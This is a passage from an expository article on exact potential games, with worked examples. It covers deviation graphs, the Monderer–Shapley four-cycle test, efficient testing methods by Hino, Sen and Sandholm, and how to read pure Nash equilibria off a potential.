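# Potential games: testing for a potential and finding pure Nash equilibria

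## Games, unilateral changes and the exact potential

A potential game is a game with a function, called the potential, defined on the players' joint choices. When one player changes strategy alone, the potential changes by the amount that player gains or loses. The potential is mainly used to find stable outcomes. A finite game that has one always has at least one pure Nash equilibrium, an outcome where nobody randomises and nobody can do better by switching alone. Many games have no such outcome, and checking every combination of choices for one soon becomes slow. Ten players with three strategies each already have 59,049 combinations.

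Robert Rosenthal used a function of this kind in 1973 to prove that congestion games always have a stable outcome in which no player randomises. In these games, players choose sets of resources, such as roads, and each resource's payoff depends only on how many players use it. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed a general theory in *Potential Games*, which they first wrote in 1988 and published in 1996. The definition of an exact potential below is theirs. Some examples predate both works. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, lists among the applications Ronald Fisher's 1930 work on genetic competition and a 1956 study of network congestion by Martin Beckmann and colleagues.

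### Finite games and pure equilibria

A finite game in strategic form consists of players $1,\dots,n$, a finite set $S_i$ of strategies for each player $i$, and a payoff function $u_i$ for each player. A strategy profile $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ lists one strategy per player, and $u_i(s)$ is the number player $i$ receives when the players choose $s$. We write $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of the players other than $i$, so that $s=(s_i,s_{-i})$.

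A unilateral deviation is a change of strategy by one player, the deviator, while all the others keep theirs. If player $i$ moves from $s_i$ to $t_i$, the deviation gain is

$$u_i(t_i,s_{-i})-u_i(s_i,s_{-i}),$$

which may be positive, negative or zero. A profile is a pure Nash equilibrium if no unilateral deviation from it has a positive gain. Ties do no harm here: a player who could switch at no cost and no benefit still counts as content.

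Matching pennies is the standard example of a game without one. Two players each lay down a coin. The row player wins if the faces match, and the column player wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Here and below, the row player's payoff comes first. At each of the four profiles, the losing player could win by turning over their coin and gain 2. So no profile is a pure equilibrium.

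This is consistent with *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951), which proved that every finite game has an equilibrium point, because the theorem allows mixed strategies. A player using a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each available strategy and cares about the expected payoff. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads with probability one half. Heads and tails then both earn 0 on average, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

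Nash's proof makes it fairly clear why the theorem stops at mixed strategies. He defines a map that takes any mixed profile and moves each player's probability towards the pure strategies that would pay more than the player is getting now. Write $\varphi_{ia}$ for the gain player $i$ would make by switching to pure strategy $a$, or zero if that gain is negative. The map replaces $s_i$ with

$$s_i'=\frac{s_i+\sum_a \varphi_{ia}\,a}{1+\sum_a \varphi_{ia}}.$$

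When both players in matching pennies play heads, the column player would gain 2 by switching to tails, so Nash's map changes that player's strategy to heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. The row player is already winning, so the map leaves that player's strategy unchanged. Nash shows that the profiles this map leaves unchanged are exactly the equilibria, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous maps from a solid region to itself, guarantees that there is at least one. The proof needs the whole continuum of mixed profiles. The pure profiles are finitely many isolated points in it, and the proof doesn't guarantee that any of them is a fixed point. A guarantee of a pure equilibrium has to come from some special feature of the game.

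### Drawing a game as a graph

Equilibrium depends only on how a player's payoff changes when that player alone switches strategy. Lakheshar and Rezagholi (2026), in *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning*, record these changes in what they call the deviation graph. It has a vertex for each profile and an edge between any two profiles that differ in only one player's strategy. Each edge is labelled with that player's deviation gain, which changes sign when the edge is followed in reverse. Each edge belongs to exactly one player, since two profiles that differ only in player 1's strategy cannot also differ only in player 2's.

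With $n$ players and $k$ strategies each, the graph has $k^n$ points, and each point has $n(k-1)$ edges. For two players with three strategies each, the graph has 9 points and 18 edges. For two players with two strategies each, it is a square.

In the "battle of the sexes", two people want to spend the evening together, but the row player prefers the opera (O) and the column player prefers football (F).

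| | O | F |
|---|---|---|
| **O** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **F** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) uses this game to illustrate the graph. The deviation graph on the left below shows each edge in the direction that benefits the deviator. The flow diagram on the right omits the numbers and keeps an arrow along each edge with a positive gain. An edge with zero gain would get no arrow.

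```
   deviation graph              flow diagram

(O,O) <---2--- (O,F)        (O,O) <------- (O,F)
  ^              |            ^              |
  3              2            |              |
  |              v            |              v
(F,O) ---3---> (F,F)        (F,O) -------> (F,F)
```

Each vertical edge is a change of strategy by the row player, and each horizontal edge is one by the column player. For instance, at (F,O) the row player is alone at the football and gets 0, and moving to the opera raises this payoff to 3.

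The flow diagram has several names. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, calls it the improvement graph; Szabó and Borsos (2015), in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices*, call it the flow graph; and *Preference graphs* (2025) calls it the preference graph. Each arrow leaving a profile represents a unilateral deviation with a positive gain, so by definition a profile is a pure equilibrium if and only if no arrow leaves it. In the battle of the sexes, the two profiles without outgoing arrows are (O,O) and (F,F).

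Even small games can have different flow diagrams. *What preferences can* (2026) gives examples with two players and two strategies each: a coordination game with two end points, like the one above, a prisoner's dilemma whose arrows all lead to a single end point, and a zero-sum game whose four arrows form a cycle. Matching pennies also cycles. From two heads, the column player switches to tails, then the row player switches to tails, then the column player switches back to heads, and then the row player does too, which returns the coins to two heads.

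### The exact potential

An exact potential is a function $P$ that assigns a number to each profile in such a way that, for every player $i$, all strategies $s_i$ and $t_i$, and all choices $s_{-i}$ by the others,

$$P(t_i,s_{-i})-P(s_i,s_{-i})=u_i(t_i,s_{-i})-u_i(s_i,s_{-i}).$$

On the deviation graph, this means that $P$ rises by exactly the deviation gain along every edge. This condition is demanding because the same function must match every player's gains. Player 1's payoff function trivially matches player 1's gains, but usually not player 2's.

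Monderer and Shapley illustrate the definition with a prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects each decide whether to confess. If both confess, they get 1 each, and if both stay silent, they get 6 each. If only one confesses, the one who confesses gets 9 and the other gets 0. The potential is on the right.

| Payoffs | Confess | Silent | | Potential $P$ | Confess | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confess** | 1, 1 | 9, 0 | | **Confess** | 4 | 3 |
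| **Silent** | 0, 9 | 6, 6 | | **Silent** | 3 | 0 |

The graph is a square, so there are four edges to check.

| Deviator, going from silent to confess | Other player | Deviator's payoff | Gain | $P$ | Change in $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | confesses | 0 → 1 | 1 | 3 → 4 | 1 |
| Row | silent | 6 → 9 | 3 | 0 → 3 | 3 |
| Column | confesses | 0 → 1 | 1 | 3 → 4 | 1 |
| Column | silent | 6 → 9 | 3 | 0 → 3 | 3 |

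The gain equals the change in $P$ on every line. Reversing a move changes the sign of both, so the reverse moves need no separate check.

Matching pennies has no exact potential. The player who moves gains 2 on each of the four moves round the square, so $P$ would have to end up 8 higher at the profile where it started. Monderer and Shapley used round trips like this one to build a complete test for potentials.

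### A shared payoff plus something outside the player's control

There is an equivalent way to write the definition, and for many purposes it is easier to think with. A game has the exact potential $P$ if and only if each player's payoff splits as

$$u_i(s)=P(s)+W_i(s_{-i}),$$

where $W_i$ depends only on what the others do.

Suppose $P$ is an exact potential and let $W_i=u_i-P$. When player $i$ alone changes strategy, $u_i$ and $P$ change by the same amount, so $W_i$ does not depend on $s_i$. Conversely, suppose $u_i=P+W_i$ for each player $i$, where $W_i$ does not depend on $s_i$. When player $i$ alone changes strategy, $W_i$ stays the same, so $u_i$ and $P$ change by the same amount.

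In the prisoner's dilemma, subtracting $P$ from the row player's payoffs gives $1-4=0-3=-3$ when the column player confesses and $9-3=6-0=6$ when the column player stays silent. So $W_1$ depends only on the column player's choice, and by symmetry $W_2$ depends only on the row player's. $W_i$ may greatly affect player $i$'s payoff, but player $i$ cannot change it, so it gives them no reason to pick one strategy over another.

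Each player therefore has the same incentives as in a game where everyone receives the payoff $P$. This common-payoff game has the same deviation graph as the original, with the same numbers, and so has the same pure equilibria. It also has the same mixed equilibria, because the expected value of $W_i$ does not depend on how player $i$ randomises.

Changing only the $W_i$ terms also produces games with different payoffs but the same deviation gains. Candogan and colleagues raise the row player's payoff in the battle of the sexes by 1 whenever the column player goes to the opera. The payoffs at (O,O) become 4 and 2, and those at (F,O) become 1 and 0. Every deviation gain stays the same because the bonus doesn't depend on the row player's choice. They call two games related in this way strategically equivalent, and infinitely many games share any given deviation graph.

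### The potential is unique up to a constant

Adding a constant $c$ to $P$ at every profile doesn't change the differences in $P$ between profiles, so if $P$ is an exact potential, $P+c$ is too. Every exact potential of the same game has this form.

Any two exact potentials $P$ and $Q$ for the same game differ by a constant. Let $D=P-Q$. A unilateral deviation changes both $P$ and $Q$ by the deviator's gain, so it leaves $D$ unchanged. We can get from any profile $s$ to any other profile $t$ by switching player 1 from $s_1$ to $t_1$, then player 2 from $s_2$ to $t_2$, and so on through all $n$ players. Each step is either a unilateral deviation or no change, so $D(s)=D(t)$.

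The potential for the prisoner's dilemma could equally well be 104, 103, 103, 100, or 1, 0, 0, −3. Only differences in $P$ give information about the game, so the value zero has no special meaning.

### The comparison with force, and where it stops

In physics, the zero point of potential energy is also arbitrary. Milchtaich (2023), in *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games*, takes the comparison with physics further by treating incentives as forces that act on the players. If the profiles are places in a landscape and $P$ is the height, a player who gains by deviating climbs by exactly that gain. When several players move one after another, their gains add up to the difference in height between the start and the finish, whatever order they moved in. At a pure equilibrium, no player can climb by moving alone.

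Bodies in physics tend towards lower potential energy, while players' profitable unilateral changes increase $P$, so $-P$ is the counterpart of a physical potential. A game without a potential corresponds to a non-conservative force field, in which the work done between two points depends on the path.

Differences in $P$ measure what a player gains by changing strategy alone, so greater height does not mean that the players are better off overall. In the prisoner's dilemma, $P$ is highest, at 4, when both suspects confess and receive a total payoff of 2. It is lowest, at 0, when both stay silent and receive a total of 12. As the players climb, they move away from the outcome they would both prefer.

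This is because welfare depends on the $W_i$ terms and $P$ does not. Setting $W_1$ and $W_2$ to zero in the prisoner's dilemma changes the payoffs to (4,4), (3,3), (3,3) and (0,0). The players' incentives are unchanged, but both now get their highest payoff when both confess, so the dilemma came entirely from $W_1$ and $W_2$.

Milchtaich shows the same thing with two games that each have two equilibria. Both are stag hunts, in which two players do well by coordinating on either of two outcomes.

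| Game A | L | R | | Game B | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 3 | −1, 0 | | **T** | 0, 0 | 0, −3 |
| **B** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | | **B** | −3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Games A and B both have the potential $P$ that is 3 at (T,L), 1 at (B,R) and 0 elsewhere, and in both the pure equilibria are (T,L) and (B,R). In game A the players prefer (T,L), where each gets 3, to (B,R), where each gets 0. In game B they prefer (B,R), where each gets 1, to (T,L), where each gets 0, even though $P$ is higher at (T,L). The potential therefore determines each player's incentive to change strategy unilaterally, but not which equilibrium the players prefer.

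## Testing a game for an exact potential

For the prisoner's dilemma, we were given a potential and needed only four subtractions to check it. For most games, we are given only the payoffs. We could guess a function $P$ and check it, but a failed guess does not rule out a potential, because some other function might fit. Monderer and Shapley found a test that needs no guessing and instead adds up deviation gains along closed walks through the deviation graph.

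A closed walk is a series of unilateral deviations that ends at the profile where it began, and its loop sum is the total of the deviation gains on the way. Each step counts only the gain of the player who moves on that step. Monderer and Shapley proved, as Theorem 2.8 of their paper, that these statements are equivalent:

- The game has an exact potential.
- Every closed walk has a loop sum of zero.
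- Every four-cycle has a loop sum of zero.

A four-cycle is a closed walk in which two players each switch once and then switch back, in alternation. Say player $i$ switches between $x$ and $x'$, player $j$ switches between $y$ and $y'$, and everyone else stands still. Leaving the others' strategies out of the notation, the loop sum is

$$[u_i(x',y)-u_i(x,y)]+[u_j(x',y')-u_j(x',y)]+[u_i(x,y')-u_i(x',y')]+[u_j(x,y)-u_j(x,y')].$$

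Collecting terms makes this shorter. Let $r=u_j-u_i$ be player $j$'s payoff minus player $i$'s at each profile, which Liu and Zhu (2015), in *On Potential Equations of Finite Games*, call the relative payoff. The loop sum is then

$$r(x,y)-r(x',y)-r(x,y')+r(x',y'),$$

the four corners of a square with alternating signs.

### From zero loop sums to a potential

If $P$ is an exact potential, each gain on a closed walk equals the change in $P$ at that step. The walk returns to its start, so these changes cancel and the loop sum is zero.

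For the converse, suppose every loop sum is zero. Pick any profile $s^0$ and set $P(s^0)=0$. For any other profile $s$, walk from $s^0$ to $s$ by unilateral deviations and let $P(s)$ be the total of the gains. $P$ is well defined because every route from $s^0$ to $s$ gives the same total. Going out along one route and back along another forms a loop, and the gains on the way back change sign, so the loop sum is the difference between the two totals, which is zero by assumption.

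Suppose player $i$ deviates from $s$ to $t$. Adding this step to a walk from $s^0$ to $s$ gives a walk from $s^0$ to $t$, so $P(t)-P(s)$ is player $i$'s gain. This holds for every deviation, so $P$ is an exact potential.

### Why four-cycles are enough

A game has infinitely many closed walks, since a walk can repeat a cycle any number of times, but only finitely many four-cycles. Checking the four-cycles is enough if zero sums on them imply zero sums on every other closed walk. Luckraz (2026), in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, proves this by swapping the order of neighbouring moves.

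Suppose player $i$ moves from $x$ to $x'$ and player $j$ then moves from $y$ to $y'$. If $j$ had gone before $i$, they would have reached the same profile along the other two sides of the square. Rearranging the four-cycle equation gives

$$[u_i(x',y)-u_i(x,y)]+[u_j(x',y')-u_j(x',y)]=[u_j(x,y')-u_j(x,y)]+[u_i(x',y')-u_i(x,y')],$$

so both orders have the same total gain.

Any closed walk can be rearranged by swapping neighbouring moves by different players until all of player 1's moves come first, then all of player 2's, and so on. Each player still goes through their own strategies in the original order, and no swap changes the loop sum. In the rearranged walk, player 1 leaves a strategy and returns to it while the other players' strategies stay fixed. Player 1's gains are successive differences of a single payoff function, so they sum to zero. The same is true of every other player's gains,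 so the loop sum of the original walk is zero.

With three players and two strategies each, the profiles are the corners of a cube. If players 1, 2 and 3 switch in turn and then switch back in the same order, they trace a six-step loop that visits no corner twice before returning to the start. Sorting the moves from 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 into 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, where each move is immediately undone, takes three swaps. Each swap replaces two edges of one face of the cube with the other two. The sum around the six-step loop is therefore made up of the sums around three faces, and it is zero if those sums are zero.

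### The test on small games

For the prisoner's dilemma, $r$ is 0 when both suspects do the same thing, 9 when only the column player confesses, and −9 when only the row player does. The loop sum is $0-9-(-9)+0=0$, as it must be for a game with a potential.

For matching pennies, $r$ is −2 when the faces match and 2 when they differ, so the loop sum is $-2-2-2-2=-8$. Going round the loop in the other direction gives 8, the value found earlier. The direction doesn't affect the test, because it changes only the sign of the sum and the test depends only on whether the sum is zero.

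Rock-paper-scissors takes more than one loop. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The relative payoff, column minus row, is:

| $r$ | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| **Paper** | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Scissors** | 2 | −2 | 0 |

There are four loops in which both players switch between strategies that stand next to each other in the table.

| Row player's strategies | Column player's strategies | Loop sum |
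|---|---|---|
| rock, paper | rock, paper | 0 + 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 |
| rock, paper | paper, scissors | 2 − 0 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| paper, scissors | rock, paper | −2 − 2 − 0 − 2 = −6 |
| paper, scissors | paper, scissors | 0 + 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the row player starts on rock and the column player on paper. The row player switches to paper and gains 1, the column player switches to scissors and gains 1, the row player goes back to rock and gains 2, and the column player goes back to paper and gains 2. These gains sum to 6.

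A single loop with a nonzero sum proves that a game has no exact potential, so rock-paper-scissors has none. A zero sum on one loop does not prove that a potential exists. For example, the loop in the top line of the table, with both players on rock and paper, sums to zero.

### Symmetric games

The two zeros in that table come from the game's symmetry. A two-player game is symmetric if both players have the same strategies and the payoff to playing one strategy against another is the same for both players. Write $A_{ab}$ for the payoff to strategy $a$ against strategy $b$. Then $r(a,b)=A_{ba}-A_{ab}$, which is zero when the players choose the same strategy and changes sign when they swap strategies. In a symmetric game with two strategies, the loop sum is $0-r(2,1)-r(1,2)+0=0$ whatever the payoffs are, so every symmetric 2×2 game has an exact potential.

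Every symmetric two-player game with two strategies per player has an exact potential, and the prisoner's dilemma is one example. The battle of the sexes becomes symmetric if we rename the strategies "my favourite" and "the other's favourite", so it has a potential too. Matching pennies also has two strategies per player, but one player wants to match and the other doesn't, so no renaming makes the game symmetric.

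With three strategies there is something left to check, though only one thing. Szabó and Borsos reduce the test for a symmetric 3×3 game to

$$(A_{12}-A_{21})+(A_{23}-A_{32})+(A_{31}-A_{13})=0.$$

Each bracket is the margin by which one strategy outscores another when they meet. If strategy 1 outscores strategy 2 by one point and strategy 2 outscores strategy 3 by two, then strategy 1 must outscore strategy 3 by three for the condition to hold. In rock-paper-scissors each strategy loses to the next by 2, so the margins add up to −6 instead of 0. A symmetric game with $k$ strategies has $(k-1)(k-2)/2$ independent conditions like this.

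### How many loops are worth checking

A two-player game with $k_1$ and $k_2$ strategies has $k_1(k_1-1)k_2(k_2-1)/4$ four-cycles, one for each choice of two rows and two columns. A 3×3 game has 9 and a 10×10 game has 2,025, and most of these are redundant.

Szabó and Borsos explain the redundancy with Kirchhoff's law for electric circuits, by which the voltage changes round every closed loop add up to zero. It is enough to check this on a set of independent loops, and the same is true of the deviation graph. In a 3×3 game, 8 of the 18 edges can form a spanning tree, which connects all 9 profiles without closing a loop. Putting back the other 10 edges one at a time adds one independent loop each time, and the sum round any closed walk is a combination of the sums round these 10 loops. Six of them can be triangles, each within a single row or column. Only one player moves on a triangle, so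 the gains cancel in every game, and only the other four loops need checking.

In general, $(k_1-1)(k_2-1)$ independent loops remain, or 81 for the 10×10 game. Hino (2011) showed that it is enough to number each player's strategies in any order and check the loops in which both players switch between consecutive strategies. The sum around a larger loop is the total of the sums around the small loops inside it, because the steps along the inner edges cancel in pairs. For instance, if the row player switches between strategies 1 and 4 and the column player between 2 and 5, the loop contains nine small loops.

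For more than two players, Hino's condition covers every pair of players and every combination of the other players' strategies. Liu and Zhu deduce that a game has an exact potential if and only if every two-player game obtained by fixing the other players' strategies has one. With three or more players, some of Hino's squares are still redundant. Two strategies for each of three players form a cube with six faces, and each edge belongs to two of them. With suitable directions, the sums around the six faces therefore cancel, so if five are zero, the sixth is too.

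Sen (2018), in *Potential games, path independence and Poisson's binomial distribution*, removes this last redundancy. Sen labels one strategy of each player as that player's zero strategy. Starting from the profile where everyone plays zero, players switch to nonzero strategies one at a time, and Sen adds up the payoff gain each player makes by switching. If $t$ players have nonzero strategies in a profile, any of the $t$ could have switched last. The totals for all $t$ possible last steps must agree, which gives $t-1$ equations.

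Sen's example has three firms selling the same good. The first two can make at most one unit and the third at most two, production is free, and the price is 6 minus the total quantity. In one profile, firm 1 sells one unit, firm 2 sells nothing and firm 3 sells two units. If firm 1 enters first, it gains 5 and firm 3 then gains 6. If firm 3 enters first, it gains 8 and firm 1 then gains 3. The gains add up to 11 in both orders. When all three firms sell at capacity, the total is 11 + 2 if firm 1 or firm 2 enters last and 9 + 4 if firm 3 does, so it is 13 in every case. Five profiles have two firms selling and need one equation each, and two profiles have all three selling and need two equations each, so nine equations are enough to test the whole game.

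Adding up $t-1$ over all profiles gives Sen's formula. With $K=k_1k_2\cdots k_n$ profiles, the number of equations is

$$1+K\left(n-1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k_i}\right).$$

The average over all profiles of the number of players away from zero is $\sum_i(1-1/k_i)$. The extra 1 corrects for the starting profile, where $t-1$ is −1 but the count should be 0.

No shorter list of linear equations can test for an exact potential. A game with $n$ players has $nK$ payoffs. By the earlier split $u_i=P+W_i$, a potential game is determined by the $K$ values of $P$ and the $K/k_i$ values of each $W_i$. There is one fewer free parameter than there are values, because adding a constant to $P$ and subtracting it from every $W_i$ leaves the payoffs unchanged. Subtracting the number of free parameters from $nK$ gives the minimum number of equations, which is Sen's number. Sandholm made the same count for games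 where all players have equally many strategies.

| Game | Profiles | All four-cycles | Neighbouring strategies only (Hino) | Minimum (Sen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 10×10 | 100 | 2,025 | 81 | 81 |
| 2×2×2 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 2×2×3 | 12 | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| Ten players, three strategies each | 59,049 | 2,657,205 | 1,180,980 | 334,612 |

The number of equations needed to test for an exact potential depends more on the number of players than on the number of profiles. Sen compares games with 16 profiles and finds that four players with two strategies each need 17 equations, while two players, one with eight strategies and the other with two, need only 7.

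If payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that any of the independent equations holds is zero. An exact potential therefore usually reflects some structure in the game. A game without that structure will fail the test, but the sizes of its loop sums still measure how far it is from having an exact potential.

### Choosing a method

Hino's squares are the natural choice for checking a small game by hand. They can also reject a game quickly, since a computer can stop at the first non-zero sum. It can check the squares in any order or on many machines at once, and it needs hardly any memory beyond the payoffs. For $n$ players with $k$ strategies each, the number of steps grows like $n^2k^n$, against $n^2k^{n+2}$ for checking all the four-cycles.

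For a two-player game, Sandholm's method transforms each player's payoff matrix by subtracting from every entry its row average and column average, then adding the average of the whole original matrix. The game has an exact potential if and only if the two resulting matrices are equal.

Subtracting the averages removes every part of a payoff that depends on only one player's strategy, including the $W_i$ terms, so if both players' payoffs come from a common $P$, the remaining matrices must be equal. In the prisoner's dilemma, both matrices become −0.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. The payoff matrices of rock-paper-scissors already have averages of zero, so subtracting them changes nothing. The column player's matrix is the negative of the row player's, so the two differ and the game has no exact potential.

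With more players, the comparison runs over every pair of players and every combination of the others' strategies. It takes as many equations as Hino's method and a similar running time, but Sandholm judged Hino's preferable in practice because it needs less storage and preparation. The averages are more useful when each player knows only their own payoffs. Each can then prepare a matrix in private, and the players only have to check whether two lists of numbers are the same. *The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (2018) gives a randomised procedure for deciding whether a game has an exact potential, in which communication grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies. The paper also proves that the same question is hard for ordinal potentials, which match only the direction of each gain.

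Sen's method is better for games with many players, if memory allows. It stores running totals for only two neighbouring levels at a time, the profiles with $t$ and with $t+1$ players away from zero. In the game with ten players and three strategies, that is at most 28,800 of the 59,049 profiles. The running totals are also the values of the potential, which is a further reason to use the method when one is fairly sure that the game will pass.

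Finally, one can solve for the $W_i$ directly. Setting $u_j-u_1=W_j-W_1$ at every profile gives a system of linear equations, which Daizhan Cheng introduced in 2014 as the potential equation. The game has an exact potential if and only if the system has a solution, and then $P=u_1-W_1$. For the ten-player game, the system has 531,441 equations in 196,830 unknowns. Adding the same constant to every $W_i$ leaves the equations unchanged, so one unknown is free. The other unknowns are fixed by 196,829 equations, and the remaining 334,612 are conditions on the payoffs, the same number as in Sen's count.

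Liu and Zhu carry out the elimination in general, so a game can be tested without solving the full system. The equation is most useful when a game narrowly fails the test. For two players, they also give a formula that projects the relative payoffs onto the nearest ones that pass the test, which none of the loop checks provides by itself.

### Smooth payoffs

Prices, quantities and effort levels often vary continuously. Theorem 2.8 still holds when players have infinitely many strategies, but nobody can check infinitely many squares one by one. If each player picks a number from an interval and the payoffs have continuous second derivatives, there is a shortcut. The game has an exact potential if and only if, for every two players $i$ and $j$ and at every profile,

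$$\frac{\partial^2u_i}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j}=\frac{\partial^2u_j}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j}.$$

A small change in $j$'s strategy must change $i$'s incentive to move by as much as an equal change in $i$'s strategy changes $j$'s. This condition is equivalent to the four-cycle test. For a rectangle with sides from $x$ to $x'$ and from $y$ to $y'$, the loop sum equals the integral over the rectangle of the right-hand side minus the left-hand side. If the two sides are equal everywhere, every loop sum is zero. If they differ at some point, they also differ in the same direction nearby, so a small enough rectangle around that point has a non-zero sum. Luckraz calls the four-cycle condition the discrete analogue of equal mixed derivatives. Hino's squares are a closer analogue because they compare neighbouring strategies.

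Two firms choose quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$ and both sell at the price $6-q_1-q_2$. Firm $i$ earns $q_i(6-q_1-q_2)$ minus its own production cost. The cross-derivative of each firm's profit with respect to $q_1$ and $q_2$ is −1. The costs drop out because each depends only on that firm's own quantity, so the game has an exact potential even if one firm's costs are much higher than the other's.

Now suppose that firm 1's price is $6-q_1-2q_2$, so firm 2's sales lower it twice as much as before. Firm 1's cross-derivative becomes −2 while firm 2's stays at −1, so the game has no exact potential. If production is free and each firm switches between 0 and 1, the moving firms' gains around the square are 5, 4, −3 and −5, which add up to 1 instead of the required 0.

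Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy (2024), in *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games*, extend the test to players who choose several numbers at once. The equation must then hold for each of player $i$'s numbers paired with each of player $j$'s. They assume that the set of joint strategies is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Without convexity, a game can pass the test but have no exact potential. Suppose two players each choose a number from either $[0,1]$ or $[2,3]$ and receive the payoffs of matching pennies, with the lower interval as heads and the upper one as tails. The payoffs are constant within each interval, so every derivative is zero and the cross-derivatives agree everywhere, but the loop sum across the gap is still 8.

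Arefizadeh and colleagues give a test that uses differences instead of derivatives, so it works for payoffs with kinks or jumps. Suppose two players start from strategies $z$ and change them by $y$, one after the other in a fixed order, and let $h(z;y)$ be the sum of each player's gain from their own move. The game has an exact potential if and only if $h(z;y)=h(0;z+y)-h(0;z)$ for all $z$ and $y$, every pair of players, and all strategies of the others. The test needs payoffs that are defined at zero and on both sides of it, which limits its use when strategies are quantities, unless the payoff formula extends to negative numbers.

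### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to add up the wrong player's gains. In matching pennies, the row player's payoff goes 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 around the loop, so its changes add up to zero. This happens in every game, because the payoff returns to where it started. Adding both players' changes at every step also always gives zero. A program with either error finds a potential in every game, so it's a good idea to test any new program first on matching pennies, which has no exact potential.

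Another mistake is to look only at the arrows in the flow diagram. If four arrows lead round a square in the same direction, all four gains are positive and the loop sum can't be zero, so the game fails. But a game without such a loop can also fail. If the row player's payoff for confessing alone in the prisoner's dilemma rises from 9 to 10, confessing is still better for both suspects whatever the other does, so no arrow changes direction. But the gains round the square, starting from mutual silence, are now 4, 1, −1 and −3, which add up to 1 instead of 0.

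Rounding can make a game with an exact potential appear to fail the test. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about $5.6\times10^{-17}$ instead of zero. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) reports a numerical cycle test on linear systems whose variables influence one another. The residual was below $8\times10^{-16}$ for systems built from potential games, while the median for the comparison systems was 0.34 with three variables and 0.75 with four, so almost any sensible tolerance separates the two groups. If the payoffs are whole numbers or fractions, exact arithmetic avoids the problem.

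Payoffs estimated from data are harder to test because their errors are much larger and can add up. In a 10×10 game, if each of Hino's 81 small squares is off by 0.01, the largest square can be off by 0.81. Liu and Zhu's conditions for two players use squares that all share one corner, in the last row and last column. Any other loop sum is a combination of at most four of these, so errors of up to 0.01 in each add up to at most 0.04.

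The last mistake is to assume that a game that fails the test has no pure equilibrium. Doubling the row player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't change what either suspect wants to do, and mutual confession is still the only equilibrium. But the gains around the loop from mutual silence are now 6, 1, −2 and −3, which sum to 2, so the game no longer has an exact potential. The test adds one player's gains to another's, which requires both to be on the same scale. The game still has a weighted potential, which allows each player a separate scale.

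## Constructing the potential and finding equilibria from it

If a game passes the loop test, adding up deviation gains on walks from a reference profile $s^0$, where $P$ is 0, gives its potential. Every route to a profile gives the same total, so we may as well take a short one on which each player switches at most once. If the players switch in the order $1,2,\dots,n$, the total is

$$P(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[u_i(s_1,\dots,s_i,s^0_{i+1},\dots,s^0_n)-u_i(s_1,\dots,s_{i-1},s^0_i,\dots,s^0_n)\Big].$$

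A program can compute each new profile's potential by adding one gain to the value it already has for a neighbouring profile, so a game with $K$ profiles needs only $K-1$ gains.

The procedure also produces numbers for a game that has no potential. In matching pennies, going round the square from two heads gives $P$ the values 0, 2, 4 and 6. On the last edge, back to two heads, the deviator gains 2 but $P$ falls by 6. So unless the game has already been tested, one must check the edges that the construction skipped.

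In Sen's three-firm market, where the price is 6 minus total output and the firms can sell at most 1, 1 and 2 units, the natural reference is the profile where nobody sells anything. The two routes to $(1,0,2)$ give $5+6$ and $8+3$, so $P(1,0,2)=11$. Sen also gives a formula that covers every profile:

$$P(s)=6(s_1+s_2+s_3)-(s_1^2+s_2^2+s_3^2)-(s_1s_2+s_1s_3+s_2s_3).$$

Firms 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so nine numbers describe all twelve profiles.

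| $P$ | Firm 3 sells 0 | Firm 3 sells 1 | Firm 3 sells 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither firm 1 nor firm 2 sells** | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| **One of them sells** | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| **Both sell** | 9 | 12 | 13 |

### Reading the equilibria from the potential

This table is useful because a game with an exact potential $P$ has the same deviation gains, and so the same pure equilibria, as the game in which every player's payoff is $P$ (Monderer and Shapley, Lemma 2.1).

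The pure equilibria are therefore exactly the profiles from which no single player can raise $P$. In a finite game $P$ takes finitely many values, so it has a maximum, and no player can raise $P$ from a profile that attains it. So every finite game with an exact potential has a pure equilibrium (Corollary 2.2). Unlike the proof of Nash's theorem, this proof needs no fixed-point argument.

A single pass through the values of $P$ finds one equilibrium. To find all of them, we compare each profile with its neighbours in the deviation graph, which takes 590,490 comparisons for ten players with three strategies each. For two players, we can find them all by eye by looking for entries of $P$ that are the largest in both their row and their column.

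In the table for the three firms, $P$ rises whenever any firm sells another unit. The only pure equilibrium is therefore $(1,1,2)$, where every firm sells all it can. The price is 2 and the firms earn 2, 2 and 4, for a total of 8. If firm 3 held back one unit, the price would be 3 and total profit 9, but firm 3's profit would fall from 4 to 3.

### Equilibria that do not maximise the potential

Every global maximum of $P$ is a pure equilibrium, but a pure equilibrium need only be a local maximum, meaning that no player can raise $P$ by deviating alone. Two players deviating together may still be able to raise it.

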